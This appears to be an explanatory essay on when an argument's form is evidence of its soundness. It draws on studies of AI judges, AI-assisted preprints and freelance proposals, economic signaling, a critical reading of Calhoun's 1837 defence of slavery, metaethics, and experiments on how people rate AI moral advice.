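The way debaters argue may be informative to an evaluator. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed about subjective questions before having them debate. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, persuasiveness is evidence of their beliefs. It is evidence of the truth only insofar as those beliefs are accurate, and nobody could measure that here because the questions were subjective.

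### When the writer improves too

A detection rate describes a checker and a set of arguments together. The same judge could catch 99% of the flaws in a solution that mentions unicorn horns and 5% of the flaws in a paper by the best model available. To see what follows, suppose that a checker with skill c finds a flaw by a writer with skill w with probability

d = c / (c + w)

This rule is invented, but it captures the idea that better writers leave flaws that are harder to find. A checker with skill 4 catches 80% of the flaws of a writer with skill 1. If the writer's skill rises to 4 and the checker's doesn't change, d falls to 50%. If both become four times as skilled, d stays at 80%. The checker would then do far better on old arguments but no better on new ones, and form would be as useful to it as before.

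The studies of AI judges mostly hold the writer fixed. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges from 2024 and 2026 the same answers, which older models had written or rewritten, so they measured progress in c alone. To measure the gap between writer and judge, researchers would have to let each generation of judges check arguments by writers of the same generation, and establish independently which arguments were flawed. No published study seems to have done this. The debate experiments come closest, and they suggest a large gap is hard to close. People who heard one expert argue a specialised question learned nothing useful on average.

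A falling detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, though, because better writers also make fewer mistakes. Suppose an evaluator passes every sound argument. If 500 of a weak writer's 1,000 arguments are unsound and the evaluator catches 80% of those, 100 unsound arguments pass. If only 50 of a strong writer's 1,000 arguments are unsound and the evaluator catches 30% of those, 35 pass. An argument that passes is 96% likely to be sound if it came from the strong writer, compared with 83% if it came from the weak one. But 95% of the strong writer's arguments were sound before any checking, so almost all of the confidence comes from the writer's record. That record may be a poor guide when the writer moves to a new subject or has a reason to mislead.

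Adding more checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues had the same model judge each of the tricky pairs several times and took the majority vote. Going from one vote to five raised the weakest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Combining models from different developers also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. If a writer and a checker have learned from similar texts, the checker may well overlook the same flaws the writer did.

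A writer who can submit several drafts gains a further advantage. If each unsound draft has a 20% chance of passing, and the drafts differ enough for their chances to be independent, at least one of ten will pass with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If someone made ten attempts to pass off a false statement with a probabilistically checkable proof, and each attempt faced twenty fresh rounds of checking, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 1 in 100,000. No such limit applies to an engineer who revises a report until the city's AI reviewer approves it. The city would learn more from the approval if it also knew how many drafts the reviewer had rejected.

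## Does form still inform when AI makes good writing cheap?

An engineer who wants a document to look careful can now ask a language model to flag the shakiest estimates and answer the obvious objections. This takes about a minute, whether or not the corrosion model is sound. The form ratio of about 1.8 measured on human writing may therefore be out of date, depending on why good form accompanied soundness in that writing.

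### Why the cost has to differ

Employers face a similar problem when they can't observe how productive an applicant is. The standard answer in economics, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), is that a degree can be informative even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for the people who would be good at the job.

*Signaling, Screening, and Information* describes two groups for whom a year of education costs different amounts, c₁ dollars for one group and a smaller amount, c₂, for the other. Suppose employers pay an extra W dollars to anyone with e years of education. Only the people with the lower cost will find it worthwhile if

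c₂e < W < c₁e

Suppose a year of study costs one group $10,000 and the other $20,000, and employers pay people with a four-year degree $60,000 more in total. The first group spends $40,000 to gain $60,000. The second would have to spend $80,000, so its members don't get the degree, and employers can tell the groups apart by who has one. The cost has to differ between the groups, not just be high. If a year cost everyone $20,000, nobody would get the degree, and if it cost everyone $10,000, everybody would.

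Marking weak points can work in the same way. An engineer who has tested the corrosion model already knows which estimates are shaky and can list them in an hour. One who hasn't might need two days to find out. If each is willing to spend one day on the list, only the first will write it. But a language model will produce a plausible list for either engineer, which removes the difference in time. The second engineer may not intend any deception and may sincerely believe the tool's paragraph on limitations.

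In the invented numbers used earlier, 60% of sound documents and 30% of unsound ones mark their weak points. Let u be the share of authors who use a tool that always adds such marks, and suppose that authors of sound and unsound documents use it equally often. The form ratio is then

r = (u + 0.6(1 − u)) / (u + 0.3(1 − u))

With one document in five sound, a reader who can't tell who used the tool should reach these probabilities:

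| Share of authors using the tool | Form ratio of marked weak points | Sound, if marked | Sound, if not marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 17% | 1.6 | 28% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 24% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 21% | 12.5% |

The last column doesn't change, because only people who write without the tool ever leave the marks out. So as the tool spreads, the presence of a good feature becomes weaker evidence, while its absence becomes rarer but remains as bad a sign as before. The meaning of an absence may change once every word processor offers the paragraph, because an author who leaves it out has then probably done so on purpose, and the reader has to guess why.

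### Complex prose in two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large repositories, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word choices in the originals and the rewrites. They then estimated how closely each later abstract resembled the rewrites.

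Their main measure of form was complexity, calculated from sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among assisted papers, even though assisted papers were more complex on average. Promotional language showed the same reversal. The reversal also appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

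Making good writing easier would, on its own, only push a form ratio towards 1. A ratio below 1 is evidence against soundness, and a ratio of 0.5 is as strong as a ratio of 2 in the other direction. Kusumegi and colleagues didn't calculate ratios, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that without AI, 40% of sound papers and 25% of unsound ones have complex prose, a ratio of 1.6. With AI, the figures are 50% and 70%, a ratio of 0.7. Starting from even odds, a reader who sees complex prose should think an unassisted paper 62% likely to be sound and an assisted one 42% likely.

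A reader who can't tell which papers had help is worse off. If 30% of sound papers and 30% of unsound papers are assisted, complex prose has an overall ratio of 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI's uses in science, concludes that detection is still unreliable, so readers will often be in this position.

Kusumegi and colleagues say their results don't establish causes. Scientists chose whether to use AI, and those with weaker results may have used it more. The detection method also covered only abstracts, and it almost certainly missed people who heavily edited the model's text. Many careful users of AI therefore probably ended up in the unassisted group, which would make the assisted group look worse than AI users as a whole.

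Publication is also a poor measure of soundness. An editor may reject a sound paper because it's dull or because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it, so the reversal may partly reflect editors' tastes. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that in 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave papers with substantial AI wording an average score of 4.15, and other papers 5.12. They also rated the soundness of the AI-worded papers lower. But inexperienced authors may both use AI more and do weaker research, and only about 3% of papers at the latest conference had enough AI wording to count. Among reviewers who did show signs of using AI, the gap was smaller, 4.78 against 5.37, because they scored weak papers more generously in general.

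The data end in June 2024, before models that reason at length appeared, and the researchers expect later models to have larger and possibly different effects. AI wording is a bad sign only as long as the people who leave it in tend to have weak content, which may no longer hold when a model also does the research well. Anyone who took AI-written prose as a sign of a bad proof would have misjudged most of the mathematics that OpenAI posted in October 2026.

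### What happened to cover letters

The same mechanism is easier to observe in hiring, because employers' decisions are on record and workers' performance often is too. On Freelancer.com, people bid for small jobs, such as fixing a website, and send a short proposal with each bid. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, which makes them limited evaluators.

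In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. They also used click records to measure how long workers spent reading the advertisement and writing the proposal.

Before ChatGPT came out, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on a proposal, and those who spent longer wrote more tailored ones. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because among workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored three points higher for it were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating.

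In the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued the same improvement of about three points at only about $10. It no longer predicted how the job would go, even though the proposals' scores were more spread out than before.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In their simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This simulated case is more extreme than the market of 2024, where tailoring still had some influence. Employers in the simulation end up slightly better off, by less than 1%, because less able workers tend to charge less and average wages fall by 5%, a saving that a city does not get when it accepts an unsound argument.

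Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million letters from the same site. In April 2023 the site gave most of its active workers a button that wrote a tailored letter for them, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the letter and the advertisement. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and offers fell by 79%.

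Only about 17% of letters came from the tool. In the invented example above, that share lowered the ratio only from 2 to 1.6. The larger fall may be partly due to workers also using ChatGPT, which the site couldn't record. Employers may also have discounted every tailored letter once they knew such tools existed, even letters people had written themselves. The workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most from the button, as one would expect if it removed differences in how much effort a tailored letter took.

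Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The link between a worker's past reviews and callbacks grew about 5% stronger, which favors established workers over newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will likewise fall back on authors' names and universities. Aaronson chose his ten signs of a bad proof to avoid relying on such credentials, so evaluation could become more elitist if form becomes less informative.

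The two Freelancer studies also suggest how a ratio could fall below 1. Among workers who used the site's tool, those who spent more time on a proposal submitted a less tailored one by Galdin and Silbert's measure. Yet Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts got more offers. Perhaps people who care about a job cut some of what the tool wrote, while the rest send it unchanged. If scientists do the same, the most elaborate AI-assisted papers will tend to be the ones their authors gave the least attention. Nobody has tested this on scientific papers, and the two studies measured tailoring differently.

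Field experiments can avoid the problem that people choose whether to use AI. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters more if applicants had written them themselves.

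### When AI makes a signal clearer

None of this was inevitable, according to Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost that this particular writer gets from AI, and some noise. What matters is whether the boost is larger for experts or for non-experts. Suppose that without AI, experts' pitches score 6 on average and other people's score 4:

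| Boost from AI | Experts | Non-experts | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Expertise |
| 1 for experts, 3 for others | 7 | 7 | Nothing |
| 3 for experts, 1 for others | 9 | 5 | Expertise, more clearly than before |
| 1 for experts, 6 for others | 7 | 10 | Lack of expertise |

Cowgill and colleagues doubt that the last case is common, though the reversal in scientific papers looks like a mild version of it. Their example of the third case is a trained artist and a novice who both used an AI image generator. Both improved, but the artist knew which techniques and periods to ask for and improved much more.

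In a 2023 test of the model, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or business ideas. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience read the pitches, knew which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the chance that the writer had a background in the field.

With ChatGPT, the gap between the ratings of experts' and non-experts' pitches shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Readers found it harder to tell who was an expert, though their average estimate of the chance that a writer was one stayed at 45%. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by 4% to 9%, and readers offered about $2 more for a background check or market research.

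That loss is less certain than it sounds. It shows up when the researchers take logarithms of the errors or measure how unsure the readers were, but the average squared error rose by only 0.003, which could easily be chance. That average was about 0.3 in both conditions. A reader who ignored the pitches and answered 50% every time would have averaged 0.25, so the readers had little accuracy to lose.

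The effect depended on where the writers came from. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts, and readers' typical squared error rose by about 19%. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and the error fell by about 16%. A second measure showed the same pattern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with limited English can steer a chatbot well only in a field whose vocabulary they already know. That may stop being true as chatbots improve and need less steering.

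### Features that should keep their value

Fluent sentences, long words, a tidy layout and a tone that suits the reader now take almost the same effort for everyone, so their ratios should be close to 1 wherever most authors use AI. Good organisation is also becoming about equally easy for everyone. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compared several generations of models as aids for students writing in a second language. It found that newer models improve organisation and content as well as grammar, and so hide how weak some of the writers are.

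Balance and hedging are also less reliable evidence when a model may have helped write the text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. A balanced tone may therefore come from the model instead of the author's judgement. Models also changed the meaning of texts when asked only to correct the grammar. If a model turns "will fail" into "may fail" without the author noticing, it has changed the claim and possibly whether the argument is sound.

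The features most likely to last are those that would expose an unsound argument. Take an engineer who can attach the raw soil measurements and the code for the corrosion model. Suppose that doing so makes the city more likely to accept the document, which is worth 10 days' pay to the engineer, and that a public finding of a fatal flaw would cost 100 days' pay. If reviewers with the files would find such a flaw in 30% of unsound documents and wrongly report one in 2% of sound ones, the expected costs are

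unsound: 0.30 × 100 = 30 days
sound: 0.02 × 100 = 2 days

Only an engineer with a sound document gains by attaching the files. This stays true if AI makes attaching them effortless, because the risk of exposure still deters engineers whose documents are unsound. Better AI reviewers would increase the advantage of having a sound document. If they found 60% of the flaws, the expected penalty for attaching files to an unsound document would double.

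Attaching the files is evidence of sound work only if somebody might open them and if authors whose work is unsound have some idea that it is. An engineer who has made an honest mistake will attach everything with a clear conscience. The files help catch such mistakes mainly by giving a checker more to work with, as numbered steps do and as formal proof does to the greatest degree.

*AI for Auto-Research* describes the typical failure of AI writing as fluent text that looks well cited but lacks support, so a long reference list is now only weak evidence that a document's claims are supported. Looking up a few of the references is still informative. If a fifth of them are invented, a reader who checks five at random will find at least one invented reference 67% of the time. This checks only a little of the content, but it takes ten minutes and requires no knowledge of corrosion.

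Local detail should also remain useful as evidence for a while. Someone who talked to a repair crew can easily write that the crew found the 1961 main under one street in better condition than the map suggested. A language model can polish the wording but can't supply the fact, so anyone else would have to invent it, and one phone call could expose them.

Demanding more ambitious work may also help. Interviewed by Benzell and Fradkin in a podcast episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested that AI makes many tests less informative because too many people can get close to the maximum score. Fradkin gave the example of a test that leaves more room to excel, a take-home data analysis, which someone who knows the subject can keep improving well beyond the presentable version that anyone can get from a chatbot. The city could ask its engineers to predict how many pipes will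 burst on each street next winter. Anyone could produce predictions with AI's help, but by spring the city would know whose were accurate.

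## Does the case for form extend to moral arguments?

By spring the city will know which engineer best predicted burst pipes, but it won't know whether it was right to start with its poorest district. A document that recommends starting there needs a moral premise, perhaps that people who can't afford to move have the first claim on safe water. An argument is sound only if all its premises are true, including the moral ones, so a reader who has checked the corrosion model and every cost table must still check the moral premise, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

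### Calhoun's defence of slavery

In February 1837, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina urged his fellow US senators not to receive the abolitionist petitions piling up in the Senate. In the printed speech, *Remarks of Mr. Calhoun, on the Reception of Abolition Petitions*, he calls slavery "a positive good" for both races. Most earlier southern politicians had been more apologetic, according to the introduction to another edition, *The “Positive Good” of Slavery*. Much of the speech now sounds absurd, but Milestone Documents' *John C. Calhoun* says people took it very seriously at the time.

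Calhoun's argument mixes several kinds of claim:

| Part of the argument | Kind of claim | How someone could have checked it in 1837 |
|---|---|---|
| The enslaved population is growing fast, which helps prove that enslaved people are happy | Inference | By thinking about it |
| Old and sick slaves get kinder care than paupers in Europe's poorhouses | Fact | By collecting records and testimony |
| The next generation will see that slave states have more stable institutions | Prediction | By waiting |
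| Black people's freedom counts for less than white people's | Moral premise, unstated | Philosophers disagree |

The enslaved population really was growing, from about 700,000 in 1790 to over two million by 1830, according to the introduction to an abridged edition of *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. But miserable people have children too, so the growth doesn't prove that enslaved people were happy. Calhoun's main inference is no better. He compares slavery with life in Africa and with the poorhouse, but it could be better than both and still much worse than freedom. He deals with freedom only in passing, by claiming that soldiers would force emancipated people in the British West Indies to work. A stronger reasoner could have found these gaps by examining the argument, without any outside evidence.

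Reasoning alone couldn't have settled the factual claims in Calhoun's speech, which gives no figures on diet, punishment or deaths, though it would have shown someone what evidence to look for. His prediction did badly, since the slave states seceded and started losing a war within a generation, but he had protected it by adding "provided we are not disturbed". He also correctly predicted that abolitionism would bring North and South into "deadly conflict". Anyone scoring his forecasts would have to credit him for that, but it doesn't show that slavery was good.

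Part of the moral premise can also be checked. Calhoun warns that abolition would end with black people as masters and white people as slaves, which he plainly thinks would be terrible. If slavery is terrible for one group and good for another, some difference between them must explain why. He mentions colour and "intellectual" differences. The claim about intellect is factual, and it is false. Even if it were true, it wouldn't justify slavery, because Calhoun would hardly have agreed that a more intelligent senator could own him. Without these differences to justify slavery, he is left with only the premise that black people's freedom matters less. Someone can hold that premise consistently without making a logical mistake, and evidence from plantation records couldn't refute it.

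A reader judging by form in 1837 would have seen mixed signals. It is a bad sign that Calhoun says nobody can answer his earlier arguments, declines to repeat them, and warns that even an unquestionable right becomes doubtful once people debate it. But by his account, the petitions he had the clerk read aloud called slavery odious in the sight of God and man. Accurate forecasters use less emotional language, so a reader who applied the same test to moral arguments would have trusted the abolitionists less. People who have correctly recognised a monstrous wrong have good reason to sound angry, so a tone that suggests carelessness in a forecast may not suggest it in a petition.

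### What a complete check would be

How one could check the bare premise depends on *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. Moral realists think that some are true, whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, the premise "black people's freedom counts for less" is false, and there is a fact that an argument's form could be evidence about.

Moral realism doesn't guarantee that an argument's form tracks moral truth. Care helps engineers build correct models because careful engineers use measurements to find and fix their mistakes. A realist needs to explain how care similarly brings people closer to moral facts. If care makes no difference to whether people find those facts, the form ratio for moral premises is 1, so form is no evidence that a premise is true, even though every premise is either true or false.

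The connection is easier to explain on two other views. According to ideal-observer theories, a moral claim is correct if a fully informed, impartial and consistent person would accept it. In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Some philosophers think that a correct moral claim is one that would survive this process. On both views, care leads towards the right answer because careful reflection is part of what makes an answer right. Checking a claim completely would mean carrying out the whole process of reflection, which nobody ever finishes.

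The detection rate still has a meaning on these views. Suppose a reader would reject 50 of 100 moral premises after years of reflection, and rejects 30 of those 50 after an hour. The detection rate for that hour is 60%, and form might help the reader guess which of the premises they haven't yet rejected they will reject later. The reader could estimate form ratios by writing down first verdicts and returning to them a decade later. But people who start from different judgements may reach different final verdicts. Calhoun might have reflected for years and still defended slavery, and a ratio based on his final verdicts would be useless to anyone else.

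Other philosophers think there are no moral truths. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie hold that people who make claims about right and wrong are trying to describe moral facts, and that they always fail because no such facts exist. If error theorists are right, no argument that rests on such a claim is sound, so it makes no sense to ask how common a feature is among the sound ones. Expressivists think that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. They could call an argument sound if its factual premises are true, its steps follow, and its moral premise expresses an attitude that the reader would keep after learning more and thinking longer. Form could be evidence of soundness in that sense.

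The same uncertainty affects AI systems that give moral advice. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that supporters of plans for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible and have yet to examine this assumption in light of metaethics.

### Using history as the answer key

Researchers could estimate form ratios for experiments and forecasts because they could use replications and outcomes to check which texts had been right. Moral arguments have no comparable check. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes this problem in MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it approximated its trainer's opinions. Anyone who wanted to teach a model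 what sound moral arguments look like would also have to decide whose verdicts to use.

One substitute is to use old disputes that almost everyone now considers settled. In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it. Its defenders tend to invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead of moral counterarguments. And its supporters avoid facts that might trouble them, as people who wore slave-grown cotton avoided thinking about how it was made. Appiah finds all three signs in the American prison system, whose conditions people usually defend by citing costs or the difficulty of reform.

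The second sign concerns the kind of reason someone gives, so it is a feature of form. Suppose a historian collects defences of twenty old practices, ten that people now condemn and ten that they now accept. The historian finds the sign in eight defences of condemned practices and four defences of accepted ones. These numbers are invented, but they would give a form ratio of

0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

which lowers an even chance that a defence is sound to 33%. With so few cases, the estimate is fragile. If one defence in each group had been different, the ratio could have been 0.3 or 0.7.

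The method looks circular, because present values decide which defences count as unsound. Appiah's signs predict what people will condemn, which is evidence of wrongness only if moral opinion tends to improve. Random errors in present values would only push the ratio towards 1, as errors in replication do. The problem is worse if an argument's form helped decide which side won. Abolitionists published illustrations of slave ships and horrifying stories of life below decks. Suppose vivid stories persuade people whether or not the argument is sound. The winning side will then have told more of them, later generations will agree with that side, and a historian will wrongly conclude that vivid stories are a sign of soundness.

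A historian could reduce this problem by using only cases on which otherwise opposed moral theories agree, such as slavery. But so few cases would remain that the ratio would be almost impossible to estimate.

A better reply is that the second sign makes sense without any list of cases. People who can justify a practice usually will once critics attack it. Suppose defenders of justifiable practices offer a moral reason 90% of the time, and defenders of unjustifiable ones 50% of the time. Then a moral reason is missing for 10% of justifiable practices and 50% of unjustifiable ones, a ratio of 0.2. This works only if critics have already made their case, which is Appiah's first sign, because people don't bother to justify a practice that nobody has questioned. The percentages are still guesses, but the direction of the evidence doesn't depend on present values.

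Historians could also test the factual parts of old moral arguments without making moral judgements. Calhoun predicted that freed slaves and their northern allies would enslave white southerners, which didn't happen. Many other opponents of reform made predictions, and historians could check which features of an argument's form accompanied the false ones. The results would show how reliable form is as evidence about the factual claims in moral arguments, but not about their moral premises.

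Appiah may also have chosen his signs with hindsight. If 100 features had nothing to do with soundness and each turned up in a random half of all defences, about two of them would, by luck alone, appear in at least eight of the ten condemned practices' defences and at most four of the others. Someone looking through history for patterns could easily pick those two. Appiah also illustrates the second sign with a line he wrote himself, in which a slaveholder says that people have always had slaves and couldn't grow cotton without them.

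Calhoun's speech only partly fits the second sign. He appeals to tradition and necessity when he says that slavery has grown up with southern society and that ending it would drench the country in blood. But he also makes the moral counterargument that defenders are expected to avoid. A reader in 1837 who relied on the second sign might have concluded that the case for slavery was getting stronger.

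The signs may also produce false alarms. Appiah admits that it can be hard at the time to distinguish a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, and his signs don't clearly separate them. By 1920 Americans had heard the case against alcohol for generations. A drinker could easily have defended drinking as an old custom or as human nature, and had reason not to look closely at the families that alcohol ruined.

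A fairer test would fix the signs in advance and draw disputes at random from old newspapers or parliamentary records. People who didn't know how each dispute ended would then classify the defences. This would deal with hindsight, but the historians would still have to use today's values to judge which side was right.

### How people rate moral advice

Appiah also writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. In 2025, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues reported in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o and Appiah did about equally well on nuance.

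Style could have produced such a result, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its writing. They used 20 of the column's dilemmas. In a pilot study, people who didn't know the sources preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The 11 academics and clergy who made the same comparison preferred it 55.5% of the time, but that group is too small to show much.

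In the main study, with 642 people, those who hadn't seen any advice said they would rather hear from the AI in 27.4% of cases. Others read both pieces of advice and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they weren't. The first figure isn't quite comparable with the other two, because it measures whom people wanted advice from rather than which advice they found more useful. Labelling the sources lowered the AI's figure by about 7 percentage points, even though the wording of the advice was identical. Meincke and colleagues say they couldn't separate the substance of the advice from how well it was written.

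The same difficulty affects an earlier comparison with students. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 Americans to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best the researchers could find among answers from 68 philosophy students. Readers thought the writer of GPT-4's passages was more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and a better person. They also agreed with GPT-4 more, but saw no clear difference in compassion, bias or emotion. Only seven readers guessed that AI had written any of the passages.

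Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but GPT-4's passages were still longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* that style explains the ratings. Aharoni and colleagues had already accepted that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use an author's word choice to infer meaning. In the example they print, both authors condemn an armed robbery. The student says the robber hurt an innocent man, whereas GPT-4 mentions the victim's right to safety and the harm of feeding an addiction. A reader who prefers GPT-4's passage may like its vocabulary or may have noticed that it gives more reasons.

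Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, came closer to isolating form. They collected verdicts and reasons on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, then asked other people which they agreed with. In the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, readers agreed more with the models than with the people. The researchers then had another model shorten the earlier model's answers and add typing errors. Readers of these versions showed no preference.

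That looks like an effect of form, but the preference had been clear only for the newer model, whose answers nobody rewrote. Shortening an answer can also remove some of its reasons. When Garcia and colleagues examined length and typing errors directly, these features affected whether readers thought an AI had written an answer, but not whether they agreed with it. Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right about the source.

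People's general impression of a chatbot may matter as much as what it writes. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice. Those who found chatbots more likeable and intelligent also considered them more moral, though the survey can't show which impression came first.

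None of these experiments can show whether readers were misled. Researchers could check forecasting tips against what later happened, but they can't check advice about a dying parent or an unfaithful friend without first deciding what the right advice was.

### Knowing without understanding

Some philosophers would object to using form here even if someone had measured the ratio. Their objection comes from a debate about *moral testimony*, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says it is true. Most people happily take a chemist's word about a solvent, but many find it odd to become a vegetarian only because a wise friend says that eating meat is wrong, without seeing why. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations of what might be wrong with this. One is that there is no moral knowledge, and another is that people can't pass it on by testimony. A third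 is that people should try to gain and use *moral understanding*, which requires grasping why an act is right or wrong.

Form seems even worse than testimony by this standard. Suppose someone gives up factory-farmed meat because its defenders talk only about price and tradition. They may be right to give it up, but they don't know what is wrong with factory farming. They couldn't say whether the same objection applies to fish, or explain their choice to a child. If morality requires people to act for the right reasons, as Kant thought, this person falls short, because the other side sounding evasive isn't one of those reasons.

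The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that this reluctance to defer is a puzzle for moral realists. If there were deep moral facts that are hard to see, some people would presumably be better at seeing them, and it should be as reasonable to defer to those people as to a chemist. Realists who think that an argument's form tracks moral truth face the same puzzle, because they have to explain why relying on form seems so unsatisfactory.

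*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) offers a good reply to Hills. It accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this shows only that relying on testimony is less than ideal, not that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. Similarly, someone who refuses to use an argument's form as evidence doesn't gain understanding. A hospital committee that must decide by Friday who gets a kidney may have to act on the best evidence it has, including how the two sides argued, and try to understand the issue better afterwards.

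Form can also help people gain understanding if it shows them where to look. A reader who notices that a defence of factory farming never mentions the animals can find out how the animals live. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* makes a related point about testimony. It distinguishes mere deference from a more cooperative kind of testimony, which it argues can be a source of moral understanding.

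The objection from understanding therefore concerns what a good person would settle for, and gives no reason to think that the form ratio for moral premises is 1. The lack of an answer key is a bigger problem for defenders of form, because without one they can't say how much weight a feature deserves.

### What stronger AI could check first

As AI systems get better at finding flaws, they will probably improve first at the parts of moral arguments that resemble mathematics and science. A good model could already tell a reader that population growth doesn't prove happiness, and could search plantation records much faster than a historian. To see how this affects form, take 100 unsound moral arguments that each have one fatal flaw. The numbers are invented:

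| Where the flaw is | Unsound arguments | Pass a weak checker | Pass a strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual premise | 40 | 28 | 4 |
| Moral premise | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 22 |

The overall detection rate rises from 33% to 78%, so form has less to add than before. But among the unsound arguments that pass, the share with a bad moral premise rises from 28% to 82%. Features that correlate with careful handling of facts, such as precise numbers, won't help much with these arguments. The reader needs features that correlate with good moral premises, and nobody knows how to calibrate those.

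The strong checker might do better than the table assumes, because it can test moral verdicts for consistency without knowing which are right. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If each dilemma has one right answer and a model gives opposite answers to the two versions, one answer must be wrong. A model that reverses 30% of its verdicts is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time across the two versions, whichever moral theory is true. The same kind of test reveals an inconsistency in Calhoun's defence of slavery, since he was alarmed at the thought of white people as slaves.

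A model can pass these tests and still be consistently wrong. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction even more strongly than people do. Maier, one of the researchers, warns that models are good at giving answers that look compelling, but that this doesn't make their advice sounder. Better reasoning could make a mistaken moral premise harder to notice if the model uses that reasoning to find better arguments for the premise.

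AI also weakens the one sign that had a plausible explanation. Calhoun had to work out his own moral defence of slavery, but anyone defending a practice now can ask a language model for a moral counterargument, so few defences will lack one. Readers might do better to demand that authors state each moral premise in full and say whether they would accept it with the roles reversed, which would make the premises easier to check. Under that rule, Calhoun would have had to say openly that a black person's freedom counts for less than a white person's. Everyone in the Senate could then have found the premise, but many of them already believed it.
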